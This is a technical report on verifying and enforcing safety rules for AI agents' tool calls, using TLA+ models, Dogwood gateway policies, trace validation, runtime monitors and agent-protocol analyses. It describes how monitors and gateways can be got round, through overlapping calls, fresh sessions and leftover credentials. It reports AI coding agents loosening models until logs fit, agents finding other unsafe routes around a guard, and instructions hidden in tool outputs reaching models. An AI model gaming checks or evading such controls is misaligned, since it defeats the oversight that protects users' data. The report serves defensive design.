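If John's agent asks for a $100 refund on order 1234 and then sends the same request again, only the first request should succeed. A rule based only on the request must allow both or refuse both. In general, if the right answer to a request depends on what happened before, no function of the request alone can always give the right answer.

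Adding the history to the request doesn't help if the agent supplies it, because even an honest agent's information may be out of date. The rule needs state that a trusted component keeps current:

decision = f(request, state)

new state = g(old state, event)

The rule for deleting a volume needs surprisingly little of it. With each operation atomic, as in the repaired specification, four states are enough:

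| State | Answer to a delete request | What leads to the next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest version not in a snapshot | refuse | a snapshot |
| In a snapshot but not approved | refuse | an approval |
| In a snapshot and approved | allow | the deletion |
| Deleted | refuse | none |

Any write to a live volume returns it to the first state. Fewer states would not be enough, because any two of these states require different answers to some series of later requests. A real service should still keep version numbers, because approvals can arrive late.

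### Dogwood and the history of a session

In mid-2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) lists Brooker as a co-author of the announcement. Dogwood checks each condition about the past against a record of events and passes the result to Cedar as an extra fact about the current request.

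The gateway can record three kinds of event for a call: a request when it authorises the call, a response when the tool succeeds, and an error when the gateway refuses the call or the tool fails. The volume's rule might look like this in simplified notation:

```
permit Delete(volume)
  when no Write(volume) request has occurred
       since an Approve(volume) response
       within the last 24 hours
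```

Whether a rule counts requests or responses matters when calls overlap. InfoQ recounts Amazon's example of three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 under a limit of $5,000. A rule that adds up responses allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. The drawback of counting requests is that a transfer the gateway allowed but the bank rejected still counts towards the limit.

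One of the sample rules in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* appears to have the same weakness. It is meant to make each approval good for a single transfer, and it permits a transfer if none has *completed* since the latest approval. Two overlapping requests can both pass:

| Event | Completed transfers since approval | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The approval completes | 0 | |
| The agent requests transfer 1 | 0 | allow |
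| The agent requests transfer 2 | 0 | allow |
| Transfer 1 completes | 1 | |
| Transfer 2 completes | 2 | |

AWS warns users to wait until the gateway has recorded the approval before requesting a transfer, but the warning doesn't prevent this sequence. An agent that waits until each response is recorded before making its next call would never trigger the fault.

The volume's rule checks write requests, so it avoids this gap, but it can still fail if a write is slow. Suppose the gateway authorises a write that stalls on its way to the storage service. A human then approves deletion of version 7, and the gateway authorises the deletion because it has received no write request since the approval. If the stalled write reaches the service just before the deletion, version 8 is lost. The gateway records the order in which it authorised the calls, but the service may carry them out in a different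 order.

### Agents with separate histories

Sharing the volume causes a more basic problem. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that the gateway keeps a separate history for each combination of session identifier and authenticated caller. If agents A and B have different identities, B's writes don't appear in A's history, even if both send the same session identifier. The gateway therefore allows the sequence from the beginning of this report, in which a human approves version 7 in A's session, B writes version 8, and A then performs the deletion. This doesn't require unusual timing, since B could have finished writing an hour before the deletion.

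Agents can share a history if they act under one identity and send the same session identifier. A gateway without authentication also combines the histories of all callers who use the same session identifier. The combined history would then include B's write, but the gateway couldn't distinguish a human's approval from an agent's. AWS calls such rules advisory only. The volume needs its own single history that covers every caller and records who each one was.

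Separate sessions suit many of Amazon's intended uses, such as limiting one customer's conversation to three transfers. But the caller chooses the session identifier, and AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that starting a new session resets a limit. Because the new session has no history, a rule that requires an earlier approval safely refuses the call, but a rule that forbids a fourth transfer allows it because the first three are no longer counted.

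A condition also can't check history more than 24 hours old, so it can't enforce one refund per order if the second request comes two days later. Changing one of these policies ends the active sessions, and new sessions start with an empty history.

Dogwood also gives up part of Cedar's main advantage, which is that Amazon's tools can analyse its rules. According to InfoQ, those tools can't handle conditions about the past, so Amazon made Dogwood a separate language. The tools therefore can't check the rules most prone to ordering errors. An owner could instead model the gateway in TLA+, with separate steps for authorising a call, carrying it out and recording the response. TLC would then find the double transfer in the sample rule within a few steps. Amazon plans to add liveness properties to Dogwood, along with rules for locks and handoffs between agents.

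A gateway can't replace the guard inside the service until it can share state across callers and tie its decision to the action. It is still useful for limits that depend on a single call, such as the size of a refund.

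## Keeping the running service within the checked model

TLC checks a model of a service, but agents call the code, which can differ from the model. *Yet more code conformance checking* (Maric, 2025) describes an example from the Internet Computer, a blockchain platform. TLA+ models revealed a fault in the platform's Bitcoin token that was potentially worth millions to an attacker. Engineers fixed the fault and verified the model, but a couple of weeks later, someone adding a feature put a variation of the fault back into the code. The model hadn't changed, so it didn't reveal the new fault, which a manual security review caught only at the last minute. Later code changes had also introduced the DynamoDB race.

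An owner can compare the service's logs with the specification, but this reveals differences only after they have happened. It is safer to generate the service's checks from the specification, and safer still to test every call against the current state and refuse those that the model forbids.

### Comparing logs with the specification

Conformance checking means testing whether a running system behaves only in ways that its specification allows. With TLA+, the usual method is trace validation, which Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, describe as a search for a permitted behaviour that matches a log:

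1. A programmer adds a logging statement wherever the code completes a step of the specification. Each entry gives the time, the name of the step and the new values of some or all of the variables.
2. A script merges the logs from all the machines into one, in order of time.
3. The author writes a trace specification, which permits an action only if the next log line records it.
4. TLC searches the trace specification. If it reaches the last line, at least one permitted behaviour explains the log.

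For the volume, the trace version of a deletion could look like this:

```
TraceDelete(a) == /\ Log[line].event = "Delete"
                  /\ Delete(a)
                  /\ status' = Log[line].status
                  /\ line' = line + 1
```

Suppose the owner has repaired the specification but the faulty code is still running. A log of the data loss would fail on its fourth line:

| Log line | Value logged | Does the repaired specification allow it? |
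| --- | --- | --- |
| `Snapshot` | `snap` = 1 | yes |
| `Approve` | `appr` = 1 | yes |
| `Write` | `ver` = 2 | yes |
| `Delete` | `status` = "deleted" | no, because `appr` is 1 and `ver` is 2 |

A failure here means that no behaviour of the specification matches the log, so TLC has no counterexample to print. The engineer instead looks at the longest match and works out why it ends there. The fault may be in the code, the specification or the logging.

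The log can leave out some variables, but TLC then tries every value that fits, which makes the search larger. Cirstea and colleagues tested a 90-line log from a protocol in which 16 participants agree on whether to commit a transaction. With everything logged, TLC explored 91 states. With only the step names logged, breadth-first search had not finished after an hour, and depth-first search, which can stop at the first complete match, explored about 557,000 states. A sparse log can also hide a fault, because TLC may fill the gaps with values that make a bad run look legal. If the volume's log recorded a snapshot but not which version it held, TLC would fill in the latest version.

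### When to log a step

A specification's steps are instantaneous, but the code's are not, so the programmer has to choose a moment for each log entry. Suppose agents may keep writing while the service copies a large volume:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:00 | The service starts copying version 7 |
| 10:02 | Agent B writes version 8 |
| 10:05 | The service finishes the copy of version 7 |

If the service logs the snapshot at 10:05, TLC rejects the log, because the specification lets a snapshot capture only the latest version, which by then is version 8. Logging it at 10:00 avoids this false alarm, but the log then shows a snapshot that doesn't exist yet, so a deletion at 10:01 would look safe even if the copy later failed.

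The better remedy is to split `Snapshot` into a start and a finish in the specification and check it again. TLC would then find a new failure, in which two copies overlap and the older one finishes last. `snap` falls back from 8 to 7, possibly after a human has approved version 8. The guard on deletion still passes because it compares only `appr` and `ver`, and if the service keeps only the copy that finished last, version 8 is lost.

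In *OmniLink*, Hackett, Wrench and colleagues (2026) log when each call starts and ends, rather than a single moment, and use TLC to look for any order of steps that fits those intervals. This check would accept the log above by placing the snapshot before the write. They tested it on a search tree whose design had already been formally proved correct and found a previously unknown bug in the code, which let a key lookup read from a version of the tree that had not yet taken effect. Setting up the check took three person-days. The method depends on precise clocks, so they haven't evaluated it on systems spread over several machines. It also slows down sharply when many calls overlap, and a log of 10,000 operations from 21 threads took more than 15 minutes to check.

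### Effort and results at Microsoft and MongoDB

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is a platform for cloud applications whose operators don't have to trust one another. Its servers agree on a shared log using Microsoft's adaptation of the published Raft protocol. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) report six serious faults in this adapted protocol, five of safety and one of liveness. The team fixed all six before they affected customers.

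Trace validation and model checking together found one of these faults. The leader keeps a number for each follower that records how much of the log the follower has confirmed. The specification left this number unchanged when a follower rejected a message, but a logged run showed that the code could lower it. The engineers changed one line of the specification to match the code, and TLC then found a 34-state sequence that violated a main safety property. A test based on that sequence confirmed that the real leader could treat entries as committed when they were not. In another case, existing tests had triggered a fault without failing because their assertions were too weak. Trace validation caught the fault because it compares every logged step with the specification.

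Adding 15 logging statements and changing the test program took the team about a day. Getting most of the logs to match took two engineer-months, much of it spent improving TLC and deciding whether the code or the specification was wrong. A second, simpler specification later took about one engineer-week. The comparison now runs automatically as the code changes, which addresses the problem Maric describes.

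In 2020, two MongoDB engineers spent ten weeks trying to match logs from the database server to a specification, and not one log matched (Davis, 2025, *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*). They needed a month to work out how to record a consistent set of values from a program with many threads. The specification also assumed that a new leader takes over at the instant the old one steps down, but in the code the old one steps down first. Davis would now correct such differences at the start and log events that are easy to observe, such as network messages. By that standard, a workflow service is a good candidate for this kind of checking, because its calls are easy to observe and its database already puts changes to each volume in order.

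A colleague, Max Hirschhorn, had more success working from the specification to the code. He checked how MongoDB's mobile software merges conflicting edits. TLC listed all 4,913 behaviours in which three participants each make one change to a three-element array, and a program turned each behaviour into a test. These tests exercised every branch of the merging code, compared with 21% for the handwritten tests and 92% for millions of randomly generated runs. *AgentRFC* also works in this direction, replaying TLC's counterexamples against live implementations of agent protocols. The volume's owner could likewise replay the five-step data loss whenever someone changes the deletion code.

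*The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) argues that both methods take too much effort to add to most existing systems. It favors deterministic simulation, in which the test environment controls the program's execution so that engineers can reproduce any run. But trace validation is becoming less laborious. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write the models, add the logging and compare the logs with the models for 48 open-source systems. The whole process, including the search for bugs, took a median of 3.69 hours and $57 per system.

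They also found that agents tend to loosen a model until the logs fit. Removing `appr = ver` from the guard on deletion, for instance, would make the failing log above pass. Trace validation can't detect this, because it tests only whether the model allows the logged behavior. An ordinary TLC run on the loosened model would immediately show that `NoLoss` fails, so every change made to fit a log needs a new model check.

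### Checking logs from production

CCF and the Internet Computer log these events only in test builds. Amazon's PObserve, which Brooker and Desai say a team at AWS built in 2023, also checks production logs, comparing them after the fact with a specification written in P. Brooker and Desai do not say how many faults it has caught.

*Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (Silaş and Crăciun, 2026) describes a similar monitor for Kubernetes, which runs programs on clusters of machines that several teams, or tenants, may share. The monitor reads the cluster's audit log in batches and raises an alert when an event breaks a rule, for example when one tenant gains access to another's resources. Its trace specification deliberately accepts forbidden events, because they have already happened and the monitor must include them to track the cluster's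 real state.

An alert is useful if someone can still reverse the damage, for instance during a 48-hour delay before erasure. If the erasure is immediate, people can use the alert only to explain the loss.

### Generating the service from the specification

*TLA PreCheck*, an open-source tool, tries to prevent differences by producing the specification and the code from one source. The programmer describes a state machine in a restricted form of TypeScript, a common programming language. The tool turns this description into:

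- a TLA+ specification for TLC to check
- an interpreter, which is a TypeScript program that evaluates the guards and computes the next state
- an adapter, which connects the interpreter to the service's database
- constraints that the database, Postgres, enforces itself

The restricted language has 13 kinds of expression, each with one translation into TLA+ and one meaning in TypeScript. To test the translation, TLC and the interpreter each explore every reachable state of a small case, such as two users and three agent runs. The tool then compares the two graphs of states and steps, and the build fails if they differ. In the live service, the adapter opens a transaction, locks and reads the relevant rows, uses the interpreter to compute the next state, and writes the changes.

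The comparison covers only two users and three runs, so it doesn't prove a match for thousands. Such simple expressions probably won't behave differently at larger sizes, though.

The adapter's own work is a more likely source of faults, because neither graph includes it. In the tool's main example, each user may have only one active run. If two agents start runs for the same user at once, and each transaction locks only the row for its own run, both transactions count zero active runs and the interpreter correctly permits both runs. A database constraint, such as a unique index on the owners of active runs, can stop the second run, but not every rule can be written as such a constraint.

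*TLA PreCheck* also scans the source code for statements that write to the tables directly. The scan can't stop a person at the database console, or a separate program with the database password, from making such writes. The comparison also doesn't cover anything outside the database, so a run with the status "cancelled" may still be executing on some machine. The tool's claim that "No bugs ship" is therefore too strong, but the tool does prevent the mistake of writing a guard one way in the specification and another way in the code.

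### A monitor that refuses the call

A runtime monitor tracks the current state and tests each call before it takes effect. Cirstea and colleagues mention blocking unsafe steps this way as future work for trace validation, and TraceFix, a system for teams of agents, also includes a monitor. Each test takes very little time because the monitor evaluates only one guard in one state, rather than searching through states as TLC does.

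For the repaired volume, it has to store four values: `status`, `ver`, `snap` and `appr`. It needs no list of past calls and no information about individual agents, though it must verify that each approval comes from a human. In a database with one row per volume, the deletion step could be a single statement:

```
UPDATE volumes
SET    status = 'deleted'
WHERE  id = 42
  AND  status = 'live'
  AND  appr = ver;
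```

If the statement changes no rows, the service refuses the request. As a second line of defence, the table can carry this constraint:

```
CHECK (status <> 'deleted' OR (snap = ver AND appr = ver))
```

Even if a programmer later breaks the guard, the database will reject a deletion that its own record shows to be unsafe.

The test and the effect must share a transaction. Suppose the monitor instead has its own database and forwards permitted calls to the storage service. Version 7 has a snapshot and an approval when agent B sends a write, and the monitor crashes while handling it:

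| What the monitor does first | State after the crash | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records the write | The record shows version 8, but the volume holds 7 | It refuses deletion until there is a new snapshot and approval |
| Forwards the write | The volume holds version 8, but the record shows 7 | It permits the next deletion, which destroys version 8 |

Recording an operation before forwarding it is safer for writes but dangerous for snapshots, because the monitor would count a copy that might never exist. Even with the best order for each operation, a forwarded write can be delayed until after the monitor has permitted a deletion, as can happen with Amazon's gateway.

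A database transaction can't include gigabytes of file data, so for a write, the service first stores the new contents under an unused name. It then uses one transaction to confirm that the volume is live, raise `ver` and point the volume at the new contents. A crash before the transaction leaves only an unused file. An effect that another company carries out, such as a refund, needs an idempotency key instead.

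A monitor can enforce only safety properties. It can refuse a deletion, but it can't make an agent request one or a human approve it. It is also a new point of failure. If its database is down, the service has to refuse every call that would change the volume, because it can't check which are safe.

### Routes around the checked machine

All these methods cover only calls that pass through the machine or appear in its logs, so they don't cover a route like the older endpoint in the PocketOS case. The volume's owner therefore has to list everything that can change the volume without going through the service. The list might include old access tokens, deployment scripts, the storage provider's web console, the database administrator's password and an automatic rule that removes the volumes of customers who haven't paid.

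The owner must then either remove each route or add it to the model. A leftover token that can delete the volume directly amounts to this extra action:

```
RawDelete == /\ status = "live"
             /\ status' = "deleted"
             /\ UNCHANGED <<ver, snap, appr, pc>>
```

With `RawDelete` in `Next`, TLC finds a violation of `NoLoss` in one step, because a new volume has no snapshot. The guarantee never held while that token existed, and the model now shows this. If operators need an emergency route, the owner can design an action that takes a snapshot and deletes the volume in one atomic step. This preserves `NoLoss`, although it still breaks the rule about human consent.

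Only the service should hold a credential that can delete volumes at the storage provider. Agents should hold credentials only for the service, and they must not be able to obtain the service's own credential. To look for deletion routes they have missed, the owner can compare the provider's audit log with the service's log. Any deletion that appears only in the provider's log was made outside the service.

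### When the record differs from the world

`NoLoss` compares two numbers in a database. When `snap` is 7, the service has recorded a snapshot of version 7, but the file may be damaged, or someone may have deleted it to save space. The data would then be lost even though the guard would pass and every log would match the specification.

A study of systems with much stronger guarantees suggests that faults concentrate at this boundary. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems whose implementations had machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. The paper traces the bugs to the specifications, the supporting tools and the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the proved part to its surroundings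 (quoted in Faria, 2017, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*). The study took more than eight months and included a specific search for bugs in the protocols themselves, which found none.

The proofs therefore seem to have worked for the parts they covered, and the bugs arose where those parts relied on false assumptions about everything else. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, gives the example of software relying on an unverified operating system to send its network packets. It adds that a specification can also guarantee too little or too much, for instance about whether a request runs at most once.

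The volume's service relies on the same kind of assumption about its storage provider, and the author can include that assumption in the model. A new variable, `copy`, could hold the version the snapshot file really contains, with an action that sets it to 0 when the file is lost. If `NoLoss` then refers to `copy` instead of `snap`, TLC finds a violation in four steps: the service takes a snapshot, the file disappears, a human approves the deletion, and the service deletes the volume.

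Reading the file back just before deletion would catch that case, but the file could still disappear a minute later, and no guard on deletion can prevent that. The owner has to either keep a second copy or assume that finished snapshots survive and test that assumption, for example by regularly restoring a snapshot and comparing its checksum with the original's. If a test fails, the service should set `snap` and `appr` back to 0, so that it refuses deletion until there is a new snapshot and a new approval.

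## Results for teams of language-model agents

Agents that share a service can wait for one another forever, even if the service refuses every unsafe deletion. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses TLC to address this problem. A language model writes a protocol for how a team of agents shares locks and exchanges messages. TLC checks the protocol in every interleaving, and the team then works under it.

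### From a task description to a checked protocol

The starting point is a plain-language description of a task, such as producing a long survey paper with four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. The system then takes these steps:

1. The language model (Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiments) declares the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the one-way channels between them. It also lists the labels that messages on each channel may carry. A program rejects declarations that are malformed or inconsistent.
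2. The model writes one PlusCal process for each agent. Where an agent has a choice, such as approving a draft or sending it back, the process contains an `either`/`or`, and TLC explores both branches.
3. TLC searches the translated specification for violations.
4. If TLC finds one, the language model reads the counterexample and edits the PlusCal. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until TLC finds nothing.

At run time, each agent's prompt contains its own PlusCal process word for word. A monitor rejects any attempt to use an undeclared channel, lock or label.

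TLC checks four properties, all of them safety properties:

- **Mutual exclusion:** no two agents hold the same lock.
- **Deadlock freedom:** the team never gets stuck in a state where no agent can take a step but some haven't finished.
- **No orphan locks:** no lock is still held when the agents have finished.
- **Channel drainage:** no message is still unread when all the agents have finished.

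Each channel can normally hold three messages. TLC reports any run that would exceed this limit as a violation. This is safer than the constraint on `ver` in the volume example, which made TLC silently stop exploring.

### Where the first drafts failed

Xia and colleagues wrote 48 tasks for teams of three to seven agents. They cover 16 scenarios, from medical consultations to chip manufacturing, each at three levels of difficulty:

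| Difficulty | Tasks | Passed TLC at first attempt | Needed repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| Medium | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Hard | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| All | 48 | 30 (62.5%) | 18 |

All 18 faulty drafts passed after at most four repairs. The smallest final protocol had 30 states and the largest had 7.7 million. TLC checked each final protocol in under a minute.

The nine tasks with locks but no messages all passed at the first attempt. One was a seven-agent version of the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which each participant needs two forks and shares them with its neighbours. The language model could already produce the standard solution, which is to take locks in a fixed order. The failures came from tasks with messages. Of the 29 failed checks, 20 were deadlocks, five were timeouts of TLC itself, three were syntax errors and one was an unread message.

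The most common deadlock, with seven cases, came from code like this:

```
either
  fromA: receive(channelA);
or
  fromB: receive(channelB);
end either;
```

In PlusCal, each label starts a new atomic step, so the labels on the two receives make the agent pick a branch in one step and try to receive in the next. If it picks A when only B will write, it waits forever. Removing the two labels combines the choice and the receive into one step, so the agent can only take a branch whose message has arrived. But a prompt can't make a language model's choice atomic, so the running system needs a tool that waits on both channels at once.

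Six other deadlocks came from an unexpected retry. A central agent expects a fixed number of messages and stops after the last one. If a tool call then fails, another agent sends its message again, and nobody is left to read it. In the survey-paper task, TLC found such a case after 97 steps. The analyst had served each researcher once and stopped. The reviewer then asked researcher D for a revision, and D requested new figures:

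| Agent | Situation at the deadlock |
| --- | --- |
| Analyst | finished |
| Researcher D | waiting for figures from the analyst |
| Reviewer | waiting for D's revised section |
| Editor | waiting for the reviewer's approval |

The repaired analyst keeps a "done" flag for each researcher instead of counting requests. The reviewer had a similar fault and needed a second repair. A test in which every first draft is good enough would never show either fault.

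### The protocols at run time

Xia and colleagues then ran the 48 tasks in simulation under four arrangements:

- **Topology-monitored:** agents have the checked protocol in their prompts, and the monitor rejects undeclared operations.
- **Prompt-only:** agents have the same prompts and tools, but the monitor checks only that a tool exists.
- **Mediator-enforced:** a mediator carries out every lock and channel operation for the agents, so they can't break the protocol.
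- **Chat-only:** agents share a chat room and have no locks or channels.

Two language models, three levels of injected faults and three repetitions brought the total to 3,456 runs. The table covers the 1,728 runs with the stronger model, GPT-5 mini. In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress.

| Arrangement | Deadlock or livelock | Runs meeting every objective | Average share of objectives met | Tool calls that hit a resource conflict |
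| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topology-monitored | 8.8% | 81.5% | 89.4% | 3.2% |
| Prompt-only | 21.1% | 69.7% | 86.2% | 7.3% |
| Mediator-enforced | 4.5% | 44.7% | 78.4% | 1.9% |
| Chat-only | 32.6% | 29.3% | 75.0% | 61.2% |

The top two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the monitor. The monitor rejected 1,354 operations, about three per run, and the rate of deadlock and livelock was less than half the rate without it. The chat-only result is less informative about model checking because those agents lacked both the coordination tools and the protocol.

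With the weaker GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and mediated arrangements and by 30 to 36 in the other two. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol with preventing much of the loss. But the prompt-only agents had that protocol too, so enforcement seems to explain the smaller drop.

A separate experiment tested the value of the checking itself. For each of 15 tasks, the team ran a protocol that had passed TLC and one that had failed, both under the same monitor. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) with the failed protocols and 19 of 135 (14.1%) with those that passed. Average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. This is good evidence that TLC's counterexamples matter in practice, but the baseline consists of protocols already known to be faulty. For 30 of the 48 tasks, the first draft had passed TLC, so checking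 confirmed the protocol without changing it.

In one of the 15 tasks, the rejected protocol let a developer hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and let the testing agent hold the build server while waiting for the repository. Without injected faults, runs of the rejected protocol met every objective. Average completion fell to 79.2% with one fault and 70.8% with two, while the checked protocol stayed at 100%. None of the nine runs of the rejected protocol ended in deadlock, even though TLC had proved that one was possible.

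### Refusal without a way forward

Teams using the mediator had the fewest deadlocks, but they met every objective in only 44.7% of runs. They typically completed most of the work and stalled on the last few objectives. Xia and colleagues explain that the mediator could not adapt when an ordinary tool failed unexpectedly. Agents under the looser monitor could try another approach.

This doesn't mean that a service should relax its guards. But a refusal can name the missing condition, so that the agent knows, for example, to take a snapshot and request a new approval. The owner can also check that a way forward always exists. In CTL, the logic of the Helensvale railway model, the property is:

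```
AG EF (status = "deleted")
```

`EF` means that some sequence of steps leads to the specified state. The repaired volume satisfies this because, from any state in which it is live, a snapshot, an approval and a deletion can happen in that order. The model should also include failed tool calls, since those stopped the mediator's teams.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one study of agents handling transactions in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, and many of them found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

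### What TLC's approval leaves open

The monitor in TraceFix enforces which channels and locks an agent may use, but not the order in which it uses them. If the protocol requires an agent to take lock 1 before lock 2, the agent can still take them in the reverse order and cause a deadlock that TLC had ruled out. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks under the monitor to such deviations. They suggest tracking each agent's position in its process, as `pc` does in the volume's specification. That would let the monitor enforce the order, but it would also make the monitor more like the mediator, so the protocol would need branches for failed tools.

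TLC also didn't check liveness. Xia and colleagues argue that a reviewer may legitimately reject a draft any number of times, so requiring every team to finish would rule out correct protocols. A protocol can therefore pass every check and still let its agents loop forever.

Some repairs made the formal model easier to check by making it less faithful to the task. When TLC ran out of time, the language model could lower the formal model's limit on messages or simplify its retries, although the running agents still retried as before. In a later test of one hard manufacturing task, TLC failed to finish within 300 seconds even at the normal limit of three messages, so the original check, which took under a minute, must have used a smaller or simpler model. Four other message-heavy tasks passed with limits of three, five and seven messages.

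The same researchers built the method, the tasks and the simulations, and they used only one model to design protocols. The run-time agents were small, older models, and stronger ones may deadlock less often.

For the volume's owner, the main limitation is that TraceFix's four properties cover only coordination among agents. Suppose an agent takes the volume's lock, deletes the only copy of version 8, releases the lock and reports that it has finished. No two agents held the lock at once, no agent is stuck and no message is unread, so the protocol worked correctly even though the data is gone. The service still needs its own guard against such deletions.

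### Checking the graph of a workflow

Many developers write an agent's workflow as a graph, with a node for each tool call, model call or human decision. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs automatically from four agent frameworks and checks them without running the agent. The simplest checks look for dead ends and unreachable exits. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends the replies.

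The tool turns each rule about order into a small automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads events. It then searches every pair of a graph node and an automaton state. A graph with 12 nodes and an automaton with two states give at most 24 pairs, so the search is almost instant. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

Agentproof reports that 55% of 18 agent workflows broke a rule requiring human approval. Xavier and colleagues state that their rates measure the tool on a targeted benchmark, not how common such defects are in production. They wrote all 18 workflows themselves and deliberately included typical defects. They applied the rule to every workflow, whether or not its task was risky, and ten had no human step. They count one of the ten as a false alarm and give a precision of 75%, leaving arguable cases out of the calculation. That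 implies three clear violations and six arguable ones.

The rule is also too permissive. It requires only that the graph contain a human step somewhere, so a workflow passes even if the branch that deletes data bypasses that step. An optional, stronger check requires every path to a sensitive tool to go through a human step.

One of the order rules seems to be the wrong way round. Its purpose is to require approval for deployments, and it reads:

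```
tool:deploy -> F tool:approve
```

`F` means "eventually", so the rule requires an approval after the deployment. A workflow that deploys before getting approval would pass. This mistake is easy to make because the tool's rule language has no operators for past events. The volume avoids the problem because its state already holds the approved version.

*GraphFlow* (2026) describes a design that gives the agent less freedom. The agent picks an approved workflow diagram, fills in the parameters and runs it. It may propose a new diagram, which enters the library only after passing mechanical checks. This design suits routine jobs. Neither kind of graph check covers a second agent that writes to the volume between the approval and the deletion, unless the model includes the shared volume.

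### Checking recordings

*AgentVerify* describes an agent's surrounding code as a state machine but doesn't prove any design safe. Its experiment measured how well several methods recognise violations in recorded runs. The test set had 15 synthetic scenarios, each paired with a safe version, and the runs were 8 to 42 steps long.

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Temporal rules applied to the complete recording | 86.67% |
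| Conditions before and after each action | 80.00% |
| Handwritten rules checked at each step | 46.67% |
| A text classifier trained on 200 recordings | 13.33% |
| *AgentVerify*'s own run-time monitor | 6.67% |

The top two methods differ by the equivalent of one scenario in 15, which isn't statistically significant (p = 0.43). The conditions on single actions resemble guards, so the experiment gives no strong reason to prefer temporal rules to a good set of guards. Dantas and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as high.

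The run-time monitor missed all six catastrophic violations. Checking the complete recordings caught all six, but only after they had happened. The monitor treats a rule as an obligation to be met within a set number of steps, and according to the paper, the violations spanned more steps than it could track. A monitor built from a workflow state machine has no such limit, because its state retains an approval however many calls follow.

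### Proofs that assume each step succeeds

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of a workflow before it runs, using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which should hold after it finishes. Lean checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs.

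Checking workflow interfaces catches real design errors. In one workflow for repairing software, no step could see the earlier conversation, but the step that verified the repair needed evidence from the step that made it. In another, an agent judged the answers to a multiple-choice question one at a time and could see its earlier verdicts, although the workflow required independent judgements.

The proof rests on an assumption about the language model, which Wang and colleagues call LLMExec. If ⊨ means "satisfies" and Π is the information available before step s, the assumption is roughly:

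Π ⊨ pre(s) ⇒ there is a possible result Π′ of step s with Π′ ⊨ post(s)

Assuming that a model with the right inputs can do its job is reasonable for a workflow meant to be useful, but a safety guarantee must cover every possible result. The volume's specification does not make this assumption.

To test whether the proofs predict success, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows. For each of two benchmarks they picked three that passed verification and three that failed, and ran them with five language models:

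| Benchmark | Passing workflows | Failing workflows | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 hard software problems | 58.27% solved | 43.47% solved | 14.80 points |
| 100 questions on AI papers | 36.60% correct | 27.53% correct | 9.07 points |

The passing workflows did better with every model on both benchmarks. But each group had only three workflows, so one unusually good or bad design could account for much of the difference. The passing workflows also tended to have better retry loops and more precise variables, so the proof may partly be a sign of careful design.

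A language model also wrote the conditions. The researchers inspected 1,460 of them by hand and found 36 errors (2.47%), nearly all of which were conditions that were too permissive. Correcting the errors didn't change any verdict.

A companion method, LeanEvolve, finds the step in a failed run whose postcondition didn't hold and rewrites the workflow. It solved another 7.47% of the software problems on average. Because it retried the same problems with feedback from the tests, the gains partly reflect the extra attempts. A fairer comparison used 20 runs that had initially failed on the questions about AI papers. Rewriting guided by the formal conditions fixed 7 percentage points more of them than rewriting by a language model alone.

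### Faults in the protocols agents share

A team's messages and tool calls usually travel over public protocols, and researchers have begun to model those too. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, translated five of them into TLA+, including MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for delegating tasks between agents. *AgentRFC*, an earlier paper with the same first two authors, gives the form of the invariants. For delegation and for closed sessions they are:

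delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]

session_state[s] = "CLOSED" ⇒ credentials[s] = "REVOKED"

The first formula means that agent A can pass on to agent B only capabilities that A had originally. Four of the faults that Zheng and colleagues report are:

| Protocol | What can happen | What the specification requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A2A | An agent passes on more authority than it received | No limit on what an agent may delegate |
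| MCP | A session closes but its credential stays valid | Only a recommendation to limit token lifetimes |
| MCP | Instructions hidden in a tool's output reach the model | Servers must sanitise outputs, but the official software library doesn't |
| Agent Client Protocol, for code editors | An agent writes to files outside its project | No restriction on file paths |

Only the missing sanitisation breaks a stated requirement. The other three involve behaviour that the specification either doesn't address or only makes recommendations about. Zheng and colleagues separate these categories, which makes their total of 35 findings easier to interpret. Tests of real software confirmed 12 of the 35.

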